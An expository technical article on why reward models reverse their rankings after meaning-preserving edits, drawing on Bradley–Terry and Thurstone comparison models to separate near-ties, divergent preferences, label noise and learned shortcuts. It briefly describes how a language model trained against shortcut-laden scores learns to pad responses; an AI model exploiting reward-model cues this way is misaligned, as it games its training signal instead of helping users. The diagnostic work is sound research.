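# Telling near-indifference from shortcut reliance when reward models flip their preferences

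## Preference flips in reward models and what can cause them

A reward model scores a language model's responses. Developers train it on people's comparisons of responses, so that the preferred response gets the higher score, and then use the scores to train the language model. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Turning a bulleted list into a paragraph doesn't change a response's meaning, but it sometimes reverses a reward model's ranking of two responses. This reversal is called a preference flip. The most obvious possible cause is that the model scores formatting when it should score content. Other possible causes are that the two responses were so nearly equal that any change would reverse their ranking, or that the people who labelled the training data disagreed with one another or made mistakes.

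### From comparisons to scores

RLHF took its modern form in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). The team showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games and asked which clip showed the better behaviour. People could also mark the two clips as equally good or say that they could not be compared. The team counted a tie as half a vote for each clip and left incomparable pairs out of the data. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to OpenAI's GPT-3. Annotators ranked four to nine responses to the same prompt, and each ranking supplied all the pairs it contained, from six pairs for four responses to 36 for nine.

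*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes a five-point scale for annotators that runs from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other, with a tie in the middle. Some early projects used eight-point scales, which have no midpoint, so annotators who saw no difference still had to favor one response. Whatever the scale, developers usually reduce the answer to a binary label, with one response "chosen" and the other "rejected", so slight and strong preferences look the same. Meta used preference strength in training Llama 2 but dropped it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains.

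*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), includes a comparison from the PRISM dataset in which the prompt asks who the South African president is. One response gives only the name Jacob Zuma. The other names Cyril Ramaphosa, warns that political positions can change, and advises checking the latest sources. The annotator preferred the second response, which is correct but also longer and more cautious. The label doesn't show which of these qualities led to the choice.

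To build the reward model, developers usually take a language model and replace its output layer with a small one that produces a single number, the score. They then need a rule that connects scores to choices. Most use the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Write m for the score of response A minus the score of response B. The model gives the probability that a person chooses A as

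P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−m)).

Equal scores give a probability of one half. A lead of 2 gives 88%. Training looks for scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, and it does so by lowering the Bradley–Terry loss, which for each pair is

loss = −log P(chosen over rejected).

The loss is 0.69 when the two responses have equal scores, 0.13 when the chosen response leads by 2, and 2.13 when it trails by 2. The loss is therefore much higher for a confident wrong ranking than for an undecided one.

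These formulas use only the difference between two scores. Adding 100 to every score doesn't change the results, so a single score has no fixed meaning on its own. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Amazon, where researchers used one open reward model on several public datasets. In one dataset, the chosen responses averaged 17.06 and the rejected ones 12.08. In another, the averages were −4.23 and −8.41. The chosen responses in the second dataset still scored about 4 points higher on average than the rejected ones, and the model was trained on such differences, so their negative scores don't mean they are bad answers.

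### The margin and the flip

That difference, the reward model's score for one response minus its score for the other, is the margin. Its sign gives the ranking.

In an invented example, someone asks how to get red wine out of a cotton shirt, and a reward model scores two equally sound responses. Response A is a bulleted list and scores 1.30, while response B is a paragraph and scores 1.25. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this margin of 0.05 means a 51% chance that a person would choose A. An editor then puts A's sentences into a paragraph without changing the wording. A's score drops to 1.21 and the margin becomes −0.04, so the preference flips to B, though the predicted probability that a person would choose A has moved only from 51% to 49%.

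In a second invented pair, A scores 3.10 and B scores 0.60, a margin of 2.50. Removing A's bullets lowers its score to 0.40 and the margin to −0.20. Counting flips would treat the two pairs alike, although the score moved by 0.09 in one and by 2.70 in the other. *DynaCF* (2026), a method for reducing reliance on surface features, therefore records both whether the sign of the margin changed and how far the margin moved for each edited pair. Researchers also cause flips deliberately by swapping in synonyms or inserting stock phrases, as in *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026).

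What should the margin be? Suppose that many people judge the same pair and a share p of them choose A. A little calculus shows that the average loss is lowest at

m = log(p / (1 − p)).

If 90% of people choose A, the best margin is 2.20. If 60% do, it is 0.41, and for an even split it is zero. A well-fitted margin therefore reflects how lopsided the vote was. Most training pairs, however, have only one label, so the loss on each pair keeps falling however large the margin grows. The model gets close to the right margin only because it trains on many similar pairs, whose conflicting labels push the margin in opposite directions.

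### Four possible causes

The simplest explanation of a flip is near-indifference. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of the prompt "name a winner at Wimbledon 2019", for which one response gives Simona Halep and another Novak Djokovic. Both are correct, and few people would have a reason to choose between them. If annotators must choose, their labels will divide about evenly, so the fitted margin should be near zero, and a trivial edit can change its sign. Psychologists have had a mathematical account of such close calls since Thurstone's 1927 model of comparison.

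Labels can also divide evenly when nobody is indifferent. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, describe a user who asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One response lists factors to consider in 356 words, and the other says in 53 words that it depends on the person. Some people want the list and others find it tiresome, so their preferences are clear but opposed. If half the annotators take each side, the loss is again lowest at a margin of zero, as it was for the two tennis players. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, identify this as a limit of the Bradley–Terry model, which can express disagreement only by shrinking the margin. Shortening the long answer may look like a surface edit to the experimenter, but length is what these annotators disagreed about.

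Label noise is different because the label fails to record what the annotator thought. An annotator who knows that Ramaphosa is president might click the wrong button, so that "Jacob Zuma" enters the data as the chosen response. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) makes a similar distinction between errors and real differences of judgment. Errors have invalid reasons behind them, and better training, guidelines or interfaces can reduce them, whereas real differences would remain. Christiano and colleagues allowed for error by assuming a 10% chance that a judge responds at random, however large the difference between the clips. A random response is wrong half the time, so even the clearest comparison would be mislabeled 5% of the time. A model fitted to such labels without the allowance would settle at a margin of about 2.94 on pairs where a faultless judge's labels would justify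 an arbitrarily large one. Noise at that rate only shrinks margins, but a cluster of wrong labels on similar prompts can reverse the ranking, in which case a later flip may correct it.

The last cause is a learned shortcut, where the model relies on a feature that predicts the training labels but isn't part of what makes a response better. This feature is called the cue. According to *DynaCF*, common cues include formatting, verbosity, tone and template-like expressions. The best-known cue is length. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that longer responses are over-represented among the chosen responses in preference datasets. Fitting a model to these labels cannot show whether a response was chosen for its length or for something that accompanied it.

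In its simplest form, as the survey by Liu and colleagues shows, fitting a reward model is a logistic regression on the differences between two responses' features. Features that tend to be present in the chosen response and absent from the rejected one get positive weights. If the only feature is whether a response is the longer of the two, and the longer response wins 60% of the time, the fitted weight is 0.41, by the same formula as before. Padding that makes a response the longer one then adds 0.41 points to its score, even when it adds nothing for the reader, and removing the padding removes those points.

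These causes can occur together, and some contribute to others. Suppose that people find two responses almost equal but slightly prefer the shorter one, a difference worth 0.05. The model's 0.41 for length outweighs that difference, so the longer response ranks first until an edit trims it and the ranking flips. Here the pair is a near-tie and the model also relies on a shortcut. Near-ties can also help create shortcuts when annotators are forced to choose. *SoliReward* (2025), which deals with reward models for generated video, notes that annotators who must choose between candidates of similar quality fall back on subjective tie-breaking. If they break ties by length or polish, the model can learn a shortcut from their labels. Disagreement between labels can have the same effect. In early experiments for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a family of open reward models, mixing pairs with opposite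 preferences tended to produce models that had learned spurious correlations, including with pure text format. One plausible reason is that when the content of the responses no longer predicts the label, the model gives weight to any surface feature that still does.

### Near-ties and small-margin pairs

Near-ties and small-margin pairs are different things, and identifying them takes different evidence. A near-tie is a pair between which human annotators are almost indifferent, and finding one requires asking several people, on a form that lets them report near-indifference. A small-margin pair is one to which the reward model gives nearly equal scores, so anyone with access to the model can find many of them without asking annotators.

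Whether a margin is small depends on how widely the model's scores are spread. For the reward model that Chang and colleagues used, the average gap between chosen and rejected responses ranged from about 4 to nearly 7 points across three datasets, so a margin of 0.05 would be tiny. The same margin might not be small for a model with a narrower spread of scores.

Crossing the two distinctions gives four combinations.

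| | Small margin | Large margin |
|---|---|---|
| **Near-tie** | The scores agree with people. Trivial edits will cause flips, and those flips are weak evidence of a shortcut. | The model separates responses that people do not. Suspect a shortcut, or arbitrary labels that the model has memorised. |
| **Not a near-tie** | If annotators agree, the model misses a difference they see. Suspect label noise, thin training data, or a cue that offsets quality. If annotators hold opposite views, their votes may have cancelled out. | If annotators agree and the sign is right, the scores are sound as they stand; a flip then takes a large change in score and suggests a shortcut, or an edit that damaged the response. A wrong sign suggests wrong labels or a shortcut. If annotators hold opposite views, the model favours one side. |

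A search for small margins would miss the upper right cell altogether. Viswanathan and colleagues scored several answers to the Wimbledon question with Skywork V1, an open reward model. Djokovic, who won the men's singles, got −1.3. Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles and is an equally correct answer, got −19.3. Jack Sock, who won nothing there that year, got −18.8, slightly more than Farah. A real difference in quality cannot explain the 18-point gap between the two correct answers. Fame is an easy guess, but the scores alone cannot confirm it. The benchmark *RewardBench 2* (2025) tests for this failing in its "Ties" subset, where part of the score depends on whether the gap between correct and incorrect answers exceeds the spread among the correct ones.

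The lower left cell causes the opposite confusion. The model's small margin there looks like indifference, but the people concerned may all agree, or they may be sharply divided, as they were over the necklace.

The right repair depends on the cause of the flip. If the two responses are nearly tied, the margin should be near zero, and if it already is, the flip needs no repair. If the label is wrong, correcting it makes the pair as useful as any other. When preferences diverge, the developer has to decide whose taste should count; Zhang and colleagues would have the model score such pairs as ties or give the favoured response a smaller advantage. If the model relies on a shortcut, fixing one pair achieves little, because the model applies the same weight to the cue in every pair where it appears. The developer has to retrain the model on data in which the cue no longer predicts the label,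 for instance by adding pairs in which the shorter response is preferred because it is better. A developer who mistakes a near-tie for a shortcut may discard a sound record of a close call. The opposite mistake leaves the 0.41 points for padding in place, and the language model trained against those scores will learn to pad.

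## Thurstone's model of comparison and the discrimination threshold

Identifying near-ties requires a measure of how close two items seem to people. Psychologists first developed such a measure for weights. In 1834 Ernst Weber proposed that the smallest difference a person can notice, the just noticeable difference, is a constant fraction of the starting amount. Someone who can just tell 1.2 kilograms from 1 would then need 36 kilograms to notice a difference from 30. Gustav Fechner later treated every just noticeable difference as an equal step of sensation. In this example the fraction is one fifth, so going from 1 kilogram to 2 takes about four steps, the same as going from 30 to 60. Sensation therefore grows with the logarithm of weight.

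Weber and Fechner could measure their objects physically, which nobody can do with the quality of an answer. Louis Thurstone, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, found a way to measure such qualities from people's choices alone.

### The law of comparative judgment

In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), Thurstone started from the fact that people can judge the same pair differently on different days, for example when choosing the better of two handwriting samples. He inferred that a sample's perceived excellence varies around a typical value from one judgment to the next. In effect, the judge draws one value for each sample and picks the sample with the higher value.

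Write μ for an item's typical value and σ for the standard deviation of its draws, which Thurstone called the discriminal dispersion. Write r for the correlation between the two draws in the same judgment. If the draws are normally distributed, then

P(A over B) = Φ((μA − μB) / √(σA² + σB² − 2rσAσB)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. The denominator is the standard deviation of the difference between the two draws.

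Suppose that A's typical value is 1 higher than B's. If both standard deviations are 1 and the draws are independent, the judge chooses A 76% of the time. Raising B's standard deviation to 3 lowers this to 62%, because B's draws now often fall far above or below its typical value. If both standard deviations are 1 and the draws have a correlation of 0.5, the judge chooses A 84% of the time.

Thurstone gave two reasons why the draws might be correlated. A judge in a generous mood sees more merit in both samples, which makes r positive. Contrast makes r negative, since an unusually fine sample makes its neighbour look worse. For complex items such as handwriting, Thurstone thought it safe to set r to zero. That is less safe for a response and its lightly edited copy, because an annotator who misjudges the facts in one will misjudge them in the other. In that case r should be close to 1, and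 even a slight difference may be easy to see. A threshold measured on independently written responses could therefore overstate how much an edit must change before people notice.

Thurstone listed five cases of the law, each with stronger assumptions than the last. The simplest, Case V, gives every item the same σ and sets r to zero:

P(A over B) = Φ((μA − μB) / (σ√2)).

People choose the better item 56% of the time when the gap is 0.2σ, 76% when it is σ, and 98% when it is 3σ. The discrimination threshold is the gap that gives 75%, which is about 0.95σ. The 75% level is a convention, halfway between guessing and certainty, and people still choose the better item more often than not when the gap is below the threshold.

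Small gaps take many judgments to detect. For a pair with a gap of σ, about 15 judgments are enough to put the expected 76% two standard errors from an even split. For a gap of 0.2σ, the same separation takes more than 300. A handful of annotators can therefore rule out a near-tie but can hardly confirm one.

The law describes one person who judges the same pair many times, but in preference datasets, several people more often judge it once each. Thurstone thought the normal distribution would usually work for groups too, as long as the group was not "split in some curious way" by prejudices about particular elements. The annotators who disagreed about the long answer on necklaces are split in this way. Each may choose very consistently, and a model with one typical value and a large σ would misdescribe them all.

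The Bradley–Terry model has the same structure as Case V but uses Gumbel noise, which has a skewed distribution, instead of normal noise (Benavoli and Azzimonti, 2026, *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes*). The difference between two independent Gumbel draws follows a logistic distribution, so margins of 0.2, 1 and 3 give the higher-scored option a 55%, 73% and 95% chance of being chosen. The 75% threshold is a margin of log 3, or about 1.10.

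If the two curves are scaled to agree at 75%, they never differ by more than about 1.5 percentage points. The choice between them hardly matters for near-ties but matters more for easy pairs. At a margin of 5, the logistic curve predicts one wrong choice in about 150, while the matching normal curve predicts one in more than 900. A researcher who measures carelessness by counting errors on easy pairs will therefore get a slightly different estimate from each curve.

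### The psychometric function

Case V describes a judge who has no bias and never stops paying attention. Experimenters who study perception work with a more forgiving curve, the psychometric function, which gives the probability of a choice for every size of difference. *Increased influence of prior choices on perceptual decisions in autism* uses a common form of it for people who judged whether a circle lay to the left or right of a screen's centre. With x as the difference between A and B, the same form is

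P(choose A) = λ + (1 − 2λ) · Φ((x − b) / s).

It has three parameters:

- The horizontal shift, b, is the point of subjective equality, where the judge chooses A and B equally often. An unbiased judge has b = 0.
- The spread, s, sets the slope. A small s means a steep curve and a sensitive judge. In Case V, s equals σ√2.
- The remaining parameter, λ, is the error rate that persists however large the difference becomes. It keeps the curve from reaching 0% or 100%.

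If inattentive judges answer at random, they are right half the time, so the share of judgments made without regard to the items is 2λ. Here, "lapse rate" means this share, although many papers use the term for λ itself. The meaning of "threshold" also varies. The autism study uses it for s, and other work uses it for the curve's midpoint. With no bias or lapses, the 75% threshold is 0.67 times s.

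The table gives the chance of choosing A for four invented judges. The first follows Case V, and each of the others differs from it in one respect.

| Gap in value, A minus B | −3σ | −1σ | 0 | 1σ | 3σ | 10σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bias or lapses | 2% | 24% | 50% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| Bias toward A (b = −0.5σ) | 4% | 36% | 64% | 86% | 99% | 100% |
| Half the sensitivity (s doubled) | 14% | 36% | 50% | 64% | 86% | 100% |
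| Lapse rate of 10% | 7% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 93% | 95% |

Telling these judges apart takes more than one column. At −1σ, the biased judge and the insensitive one both choose A 36% of the time. Their rates differ at +1σ because bias raises the whole curve, while low sensitivity moves it closer to 50% on both sides. Lapses also move it closer to 50%, but most strongly where the choice should be easiest, and at 10σ only the inattentive judge still makes mistakes.

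Ignoring lapses therefore distorts the other estimates. Suppose a researcher has data only at 3σ and assumes that nobody lapses. From the inattentive judge's 93%, the researcher would estimate a threshold of about 1.34σ, but the threshold for that judge's attentive choices is 0.95σ. *Enhancing simulations with intra-subject variability for improved psychophysical assessments* lets λ vary between 0 and 0.1 during fitting, because a free lapse parameter reduces the bias from scattered lapses.

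In simulations for *Psychophysics with children*, fitting a whole curve gave less biased thresholds than two estimates taken straight from adaptive tests, in which earlier answers determine the next difficulty. This held even with the lapse parameter set to zero, so the parameter isn't the only protection against bias. The same study estimated lapse rates from 16 very easy "catch" trials, doubling the raw error rate to allow for lucky guesses. With so few trials, a single error raised the estimate from zero to 12.5%.

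Low sensitivity or too narrow a range of difficulties can also cause errors on the easiest items tested, so *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* counts as lapses only the errors that would remain at the far ends of the curve. In the table, the insensitive judge gets 14% of the 3σ pairs wrong without lapsing. *Trial-history biases in evidence accumulation can give rise to apparent lapses* adds another cause, bias carried over from earlier trials, which is harder to spot. Its curve has a separate lapse rate at each end, so errors can favour one side more than the other.

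Preference data needs to cover a wide range of differences to estimate all three parameters. Pairs with differences near zero are needed to estimate the bias, moderate differences to estimate the slope, and obvious differences to estimate the lapse rate. These parameters can also help separate the causes of flips, but only if the experimenter has some measure of x other than the choices.

### When "no preference" is an answer

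Thurstone allowed no "equal" judgments and assumed that a judge who perceived any difference would act on it. He doubted that this was quite right for very small differences but left the effect out of his analysis, while other writers made it central to theirs.

Economists usually assume that indifference is transitive, meaning that someone who is indifferent between A and B, and between B and C, is also indifferent between A and C. *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination* (Luce, 1956) dropped that assumption. Luce's example is a person who prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. An experimenter prepares 401 cups, ranging from one cube to five, each with a hundredth of a cube more sugar than the one before. The person cannot taste the difference between neighbouring cups and so has no preference between them, yet prefers the first cup to the last.

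A semiorder is a preference relation with this property. In its simplest form, someone prefers A to B if A's value exceeds B's by more than a fixed amount δ, and is indifferent if the two values differ by δ or less. With δ = 1 and values of 0, 0.7 and 1.4, the middle item ties with both of the others, but the highest beats the lowest. Luce also let δ, the just noticeable difference, change with the level of value. *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market* describes the economists' standard model as an idealisation that sets the just noticeable difference to zero.

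A developer building a dataset therefore cannot group near-tied responses as "equally good" and assume that all the responses in a group are interchangeable. A chain of edits, each too small to matter to anyone, can end in a response that everyone thinks is worse.

A semiorder also differs from Thurstone's model below the threshold, where Luce's judge has no preference but Thurstone's judge still chooses the better item somewhat more than half the time. Benavoli and Azzimonti accordingly use separate models for inconsistent choices caused by a limit of discernibility and those caused by random noise. They use another model for inconsistency caused by conflicting values.

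Two extensions of the Bradley–Terry model combine noise with an explicit tie. Rao and Kupper's 1967 model in effect gives the logistic judge a zone of indifference. With margin m and a half-width η for the zone,

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(m − η))),

P(B) = 1 / (1 + exp(m + η)),

and the rest of the probability goes to a tie. Davidson's 1970 model instead gives the tie a weight of its own, ν, alongside the weights of the two items:

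P(tie) = ν / (exp(m/2) + exp(−m/2) + ν).

The probabilities of choosing A and B have the same denominator, with exp(m/2) and exp(−m/2) on top.

If both models are set so that equal responses tie one time in three, Rao and Kupper's model predicts 7% ties at a margin of 3, and Davidson's predicts about 18%. Developers often discard ties, and the models also differ on the effect of doing so. At a margin of 1, the odds among the remaining choices are 2.7 to 1 under Davidson's model, the same as under the Bradley–Terry model. Under Rao and Kupper's model they are 3.7 to 1, so a Bradley–Terry fit to the remaining labels would give a margin of 1.31. If annotators follow Rao and Kupper's model, discarding their ties makes every remaining preference look stronger than it was.

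### Why choices alone do not separate value from noise

In Thurstone's model, the expected vote share depends only on the ratio of the gap in value to the noise, measured as the standard deviation of the difference. A 60% vote fits a gap of 0.25 with a standard deviation of 1 as well as it fits a gap of 2.5 with a standard deviation of 10. The first could describe two nearly equal answers that people judge carefully, and the second two very different answers that people judge erratically. More votes give a more precise estimate of the ratio, which a single label can't determine, but they don't show which description is right.

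When the vote is even, the estimated gap is zero whatever the noise, so the vote alone gives no information about how much the noise differs between the two tennis players and the two necklace answers.

Thurstone's *Equally Often Noticed Differences* describes three specimens, A, B and C, each with a standard deviation one and a half times that of the one before. Judges prefer B to A 71% of the time and C to B 71% of the time, yet the gap between B and C is one and a half times the gap between A and B. Steps that judges notice equally often, which Fechner treated as equal, are therefore equal only if the noise is equal too. No one can measure the noise of one item directly because, as *A Mental Unit of Measurement* points out, each judgment contains the errors of at least two items.

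Thurstone addressed this by comparing several items with one another. One item's value serves as the zero point and its standard deviation as the unit. If the draws are uncorrelated, four items leave six unknowns, and their six pairs supply six equations. If the correlation is also unknown but the same for every pair, five items leave nine unknowns and supply ten equations. However, each equation needs a proportion, which must be estimated from many judgments of the same pair. A typical preference dataset has two responses to a prompt and one label. Even a dataset with many responses per prompt would not show how the unit for one prompt relates to the unit for another, because people compare only answers to the same prompt.

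The confusion of scale and noise affects current training methods as well. Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Its loss is

−log(1 / (1 + exp(−βΔ))),

where Δ measures how far training has raised the chosen response's log-probability relative to the rejected one's. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, shows that the coefficient β contains the annotators' noise in its denominator. Since only the product of β and Δ enters the loss, a Δ of 100 with β at 0.01 gives the same loss as a Δ of 10 with β at 0.1. In Kruzhilov's experiments, runs with almost identical loss curves ended several times as far from the starting model as one another. Replacing the logistic curve with Thurstone's normal one doesn't remove the problem.

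### Adding anchors

Fang and colleagues try to recover value and noise together. Their reward model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each response, and predicts choices with Thurstone's formula for uncorrelated draws. It also trains on two yes-or-no labels per response, the anchors, which record whether the response's value clears a low bar, τ1, and a high bar, τ2.

Let z1 and z2 be the points on the standard normal scale that correspond to the shares of judgments in which the response clears the low and high bars. Two equations then determine the two unknowns:

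σ = (τ2 − τ1) / (z1 − z2) and μ = τ1 + σz1.

With the bars at −1 and 1, a response that clears the low bar in 84% of judgments and the high bar in 16% has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A response that clears them in 60% and 40% also has a mean of 0, but its standard deviation is about 3.9. People who compared the two responses would divide evenly, and the vote would not show that opinions of the second vary almost four times as much.

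In a simulation where the true values were known, the model with anchors recovered both means and standard deviations, unlike models trained on comparisons alone. It clearly outperformed the Gaussian model without anchors even when the experimenters randomly changed up to 40% of the anchor labels.

Real preference datasets rarely include such labels, so the team generated them. They scored every response with a small Skywork-Reward-V2 model or with one of two DeepSeek language models as judge, and placed the bars at the 25th and 75th percentiles of the scores. They then trained reward models of several sizes on datasets with divided votes and tested them on RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs with a known better response. The table gives the accuracy of the models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. The last column covers the three sources of anchors.

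| Training data and model size | Bradley–Terry | Gaussian without anchors | Gaussian with anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, 1B | 44.7% | 48.1% | 55.6–67.0% |
| MultiPref, 8B | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.7–83.1% |
| HelpSteer2, 1B | 72.2% | 68.7% | 72.7–74.9% |
| HelpSteer2, 8B | 87.1% | 88.2% | 87.6–88.8% |
| HelpSteer3, 1B | 69.1% | 65.7% | 70.0–71.6% |
| PersonalLLM, 1B | 71.3% | 70.6% | 70.3–71.7% |

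Predicting a standard deviation without anchors made the model less accurate than Bradley–Terry in three of the six rows. With anchors, the model was usually more accurate than Bradley–Terry, but the large gains came from MultiPref. On PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences, the 8-billion-parameter models gained less than two points over Bradley–Terry. The predicted probabilities sometimes improved when accuracy did not. For the 1-billion-parameter models trained on PersonalLLM, the average loss on RewardBench fell from 0.72 to between 0.63 and 0.65.

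The team also used the models to pick the best of up to 64 responses. Subtracting a multiple of σ from μ to penalize uncertainty led to better picks, as judged by a separate, larger reward model. When they trained a language model against the scores, training soon went wrong with the Gaussian model without anchors but remained stable with the anchored versions.

It is hard to say how much of this comes from separating value and noise, because the anchors carry information from strong graders that none of the baselines received. The Skywork grader alone scored 93.1% on RewardBench, more than any model in the table. Copying the grader cannot fully explain the results, since the 8-billion-parameter MultiPref model trained with anchors from the weaker DeepSeek judge scored 83.1%, above the judge's own 81.7%. A fairer test would give a Bradley–Terry model the same extra labels.

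The proof also requires anchor labels that vary as the annotators' own perceptions do, so that the share clearing each bar reflects their disagreement. But in the experiments, one grader gave each response a single fixed verdict. The model's learned σ may partly describe how the grader's scores vary among similar responses, and there was no human measurement of σ to check it against.

Fang and colleagues count a tie as half a vote for each response, so one vote for A and three ties produce the same 62.5% as five votes for A and three for B. They then discard every pair whose votes are exactly even, whether all the annotators called it a tie or they split evenly between firm, opposite views. This removes the cases where the distinction between indifference and disagreement matters most.

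## How to tell the causes of a flip apart

In Thurstone's model, noise makes people judge the same pair differently on different days. A reward model has no such noise. Apart from tiny numerical differences between runs, it gives the same text the same score every time, so running it again shows nothing about how close the call was. (Language models that judge by writing out a verdict are less steady. According to *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), two of them changed some verdicts on identical reruns, even with random sampling switched off.)

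An experimenter can instead reword a pair many times without changing its meaning and measure the margin each time. The spread of these margins is the reward model's counterpart to a judge's noise. A margin of 0.5 can easily flip if rewording typically moves it by 1, but is unlikely to if the typical change is 0.05.

### The chance of a flip

The following calculation applies Thurstone's reasoning to these margins, using invented numbers. It is an inference from standard models, not a published result.

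Suppose that response A leads B by a margin of m, and that an edit changes the margin by a normally distributed amount with mean δ and standard deviation τ. The preference flips if the new margin falls below zero, so

P(flip) = Φ((−m − δ) / τ).

Here δ is the average shift the edit causes in one direction, and τ measures how much that shift varies. If the experimenter rewords both responses independently and each score varies with a standard deviation of s, then τ is s√2, as in Case V.

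The table uses τ = 0.5. In the first row, the edits have no average effect. In the second, they remove a cue that raises A's score by 1.5 points on average.

| Original margin | 0.1 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shortcut (δ = 0) | 42% | 2% | almost 0% |
| Shortcut (δ = −1.5) | 99.7% | 84% | 16% |

Flips almost disappear once the margin is a few times τ, unless there is a shortcut, in which case they continue well beyond that range. Both rows have their highest flip rates at the smallest margins, so a cluster of flips there doesn't by itself indicate near-indifference.

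Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *When Irrelevant Text Matters*, found that flips were most common at small margins, as they would be if the models were merely unsure, even though irrelevant text was pushing the answers toward "no". They tested models that answer yes-or-no questions about images, and took the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no" as the margin. Adding a passage unrelated to the image changed a margin of m to roughly am + b. For LLaVA-1.5-7B on POPE, a benchmark that asks whether an object is in a picture, a was 0.55 and b was −1.05, so by that fit a "yes" stayed a "yes" only if its original margin was above 1.9.

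### Why the flip rate is not enough

In the invented example, a flip rate of 42% could come from pairs with a margin of 0.1 and no shortcut, or equally from pairs with a margin of 1.6 and a shift of −1.5.

The flip rate also depends on the margins of the pairs tested. Edits with no average effect and τ = 0.5 flip 4% of pairs if margins are spread evenly between 0 and 5, but 20% if they are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Wang and colleagues' results include an example. On MME, a broader benchmark, LLaVA's fitted values were almost the same as on POPE (0.54 and −1.08), yet the irrelevant text flipped 9.0% of its answers on MME and only 2.3% on POPE.

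Learning theory also has a way to describe how many close calls a dataset contains. In *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025) consider the probability that people choose the best response over a rival. They assume that the share of prompts on which this probability exceeds one half by no more than t is at most c·t^(α/(1−α)), where a larger α means clearer preferences. Halving t halves this limit if α is 1/2 and quarters it if α is 2/3. Even a reward model that matched people's preferences perfectly would flip more often on a dataset with α = 1/2 than on one with α = 2/3, if both had as many close calls as their limits allow.

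A high flip rate can also result from searching for flips. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* counts a reward model as unstable on a pair if any edit reverses the model's ranking but not people's. One of its procedures keeps rewriting the responses until that happens. In the invented example, when the margin is 1 and there is no shortcut, a single edit flips the pair only 2.3% of the time, but 30 independent edits have an even chance of producing at least one flip. A successful search therefore proves that a flip is possible, but not that edits of that kind push the margin one way.

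### Which way the margin moves

The direction of the shift is better evidence, if the experimenter measures it relative to the cue. Suppose an experimenter lengthens one response in each of many pairs, and the lengthened response was initially preferred in half of them. If length doesn't matter, about 20 of every 40 flips should be toward the lengthened response. If 30 are, chance is a poor explanation, because it would produce a split at least that uneven only about 0.2% of the time. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) uses a similar breakdown for language-model judges that assess whether a passage is biased. It separates flips from neutral to biased, from biased to neutral, and from one direction of bias to the other.

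Measuring the shift relative to the winner would be misleading. If the experimenter edits only the higher-scored response, every flip goes against that response, whatever the cause. The average shift also tends to go against the winner, because some responses are ahead partly because their wording happened to raise their score. Suppose a pair's average margin over all possible wordings varies between pairs with a standard deviation of 1, and the particular wording adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. A pair with an observed margin of 2 then has an expected average margin of 1.6, so rewording it lowers the margin by 0.4 on average, even though no shortcut is involved. *DynaCF*, which edits only the chosen response and uses the absolute size of the shift, cannot separate this effect from the effect of a cue.

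### The mark of each cause

Each cause should leave a different pattern in the reward model's margins, in people's judgments, or in both.

| Cause | Reward model's margins after edits | Human judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Near-indifference | Flips only at small margins, in both directions | Many ties when the form allows them |
| Diverging preferences | Often the same as for near-indifference | Few ties; each person is consistent, but people disagree |
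| Label noise | Scattered errors shrink margins; clustered errors reverse them on some kinds of prompt | Errors on easy pairs |
| Shortcut | A shift toward the cue that grows with the amount of it, even on clear pairs | A smaller shift, none, or one in the opposite direction |

The first two rows differ only in the human judgments, and only if annotators can report a tie. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026), which presents a statistical method for combining conflicting judgments, proves that forced choices cannot reveal how many people saw a tie. If 60% of annotators choose A when they have to pick one, it could be that 60% prefer A and 40% prefer B, or that 20% prefer A and the other 80% see no difference and choose at random. Both cases predict the same labels, so collecting more forced choices wouldn't help. With a tie option, most annotators in the second case would report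 a tie. Asking the same people again would then show whether those who did choose stick to their choice.

A shortcut moves the point of subjective equality. If extra length adds 1.5 points to response A's score, A and B get equal scores only when A's other qualities earn it 1.5 points less in total than B's. Doubling the extra length should move the point of equality further.

Perception researchers routinely compare this point across conditions. In *Effects of motion cueing on longitudinal acceleration perception in a driving simulator* (2026), drivers judged which of two accelerations was higher under three simulator motion settings. A logistic curve fitted for each setting gives the point of subjective equality and the threshold. In a reward-model test, the amount of the cue would replace the motion setting.

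Label noise is easiest to detect on easy pairs, because honest uncertainty also produces errors on close ones. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) simulates annotators who often err when the items they compare are close and rarely err when the items are far apart. The simulated labels would look much like those of careful people judging near-ties. To check an existing dataset, a developer could ask several careful annotators to relabel a sample of easy pairs, then count how often the recorded label contradicts a unanimous vote.

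### Why near-ties are the cleanest test for a shortcut

A single flip on a near-tie means little, but a consistent lead for one kind of response across many near-ties means a great deal.

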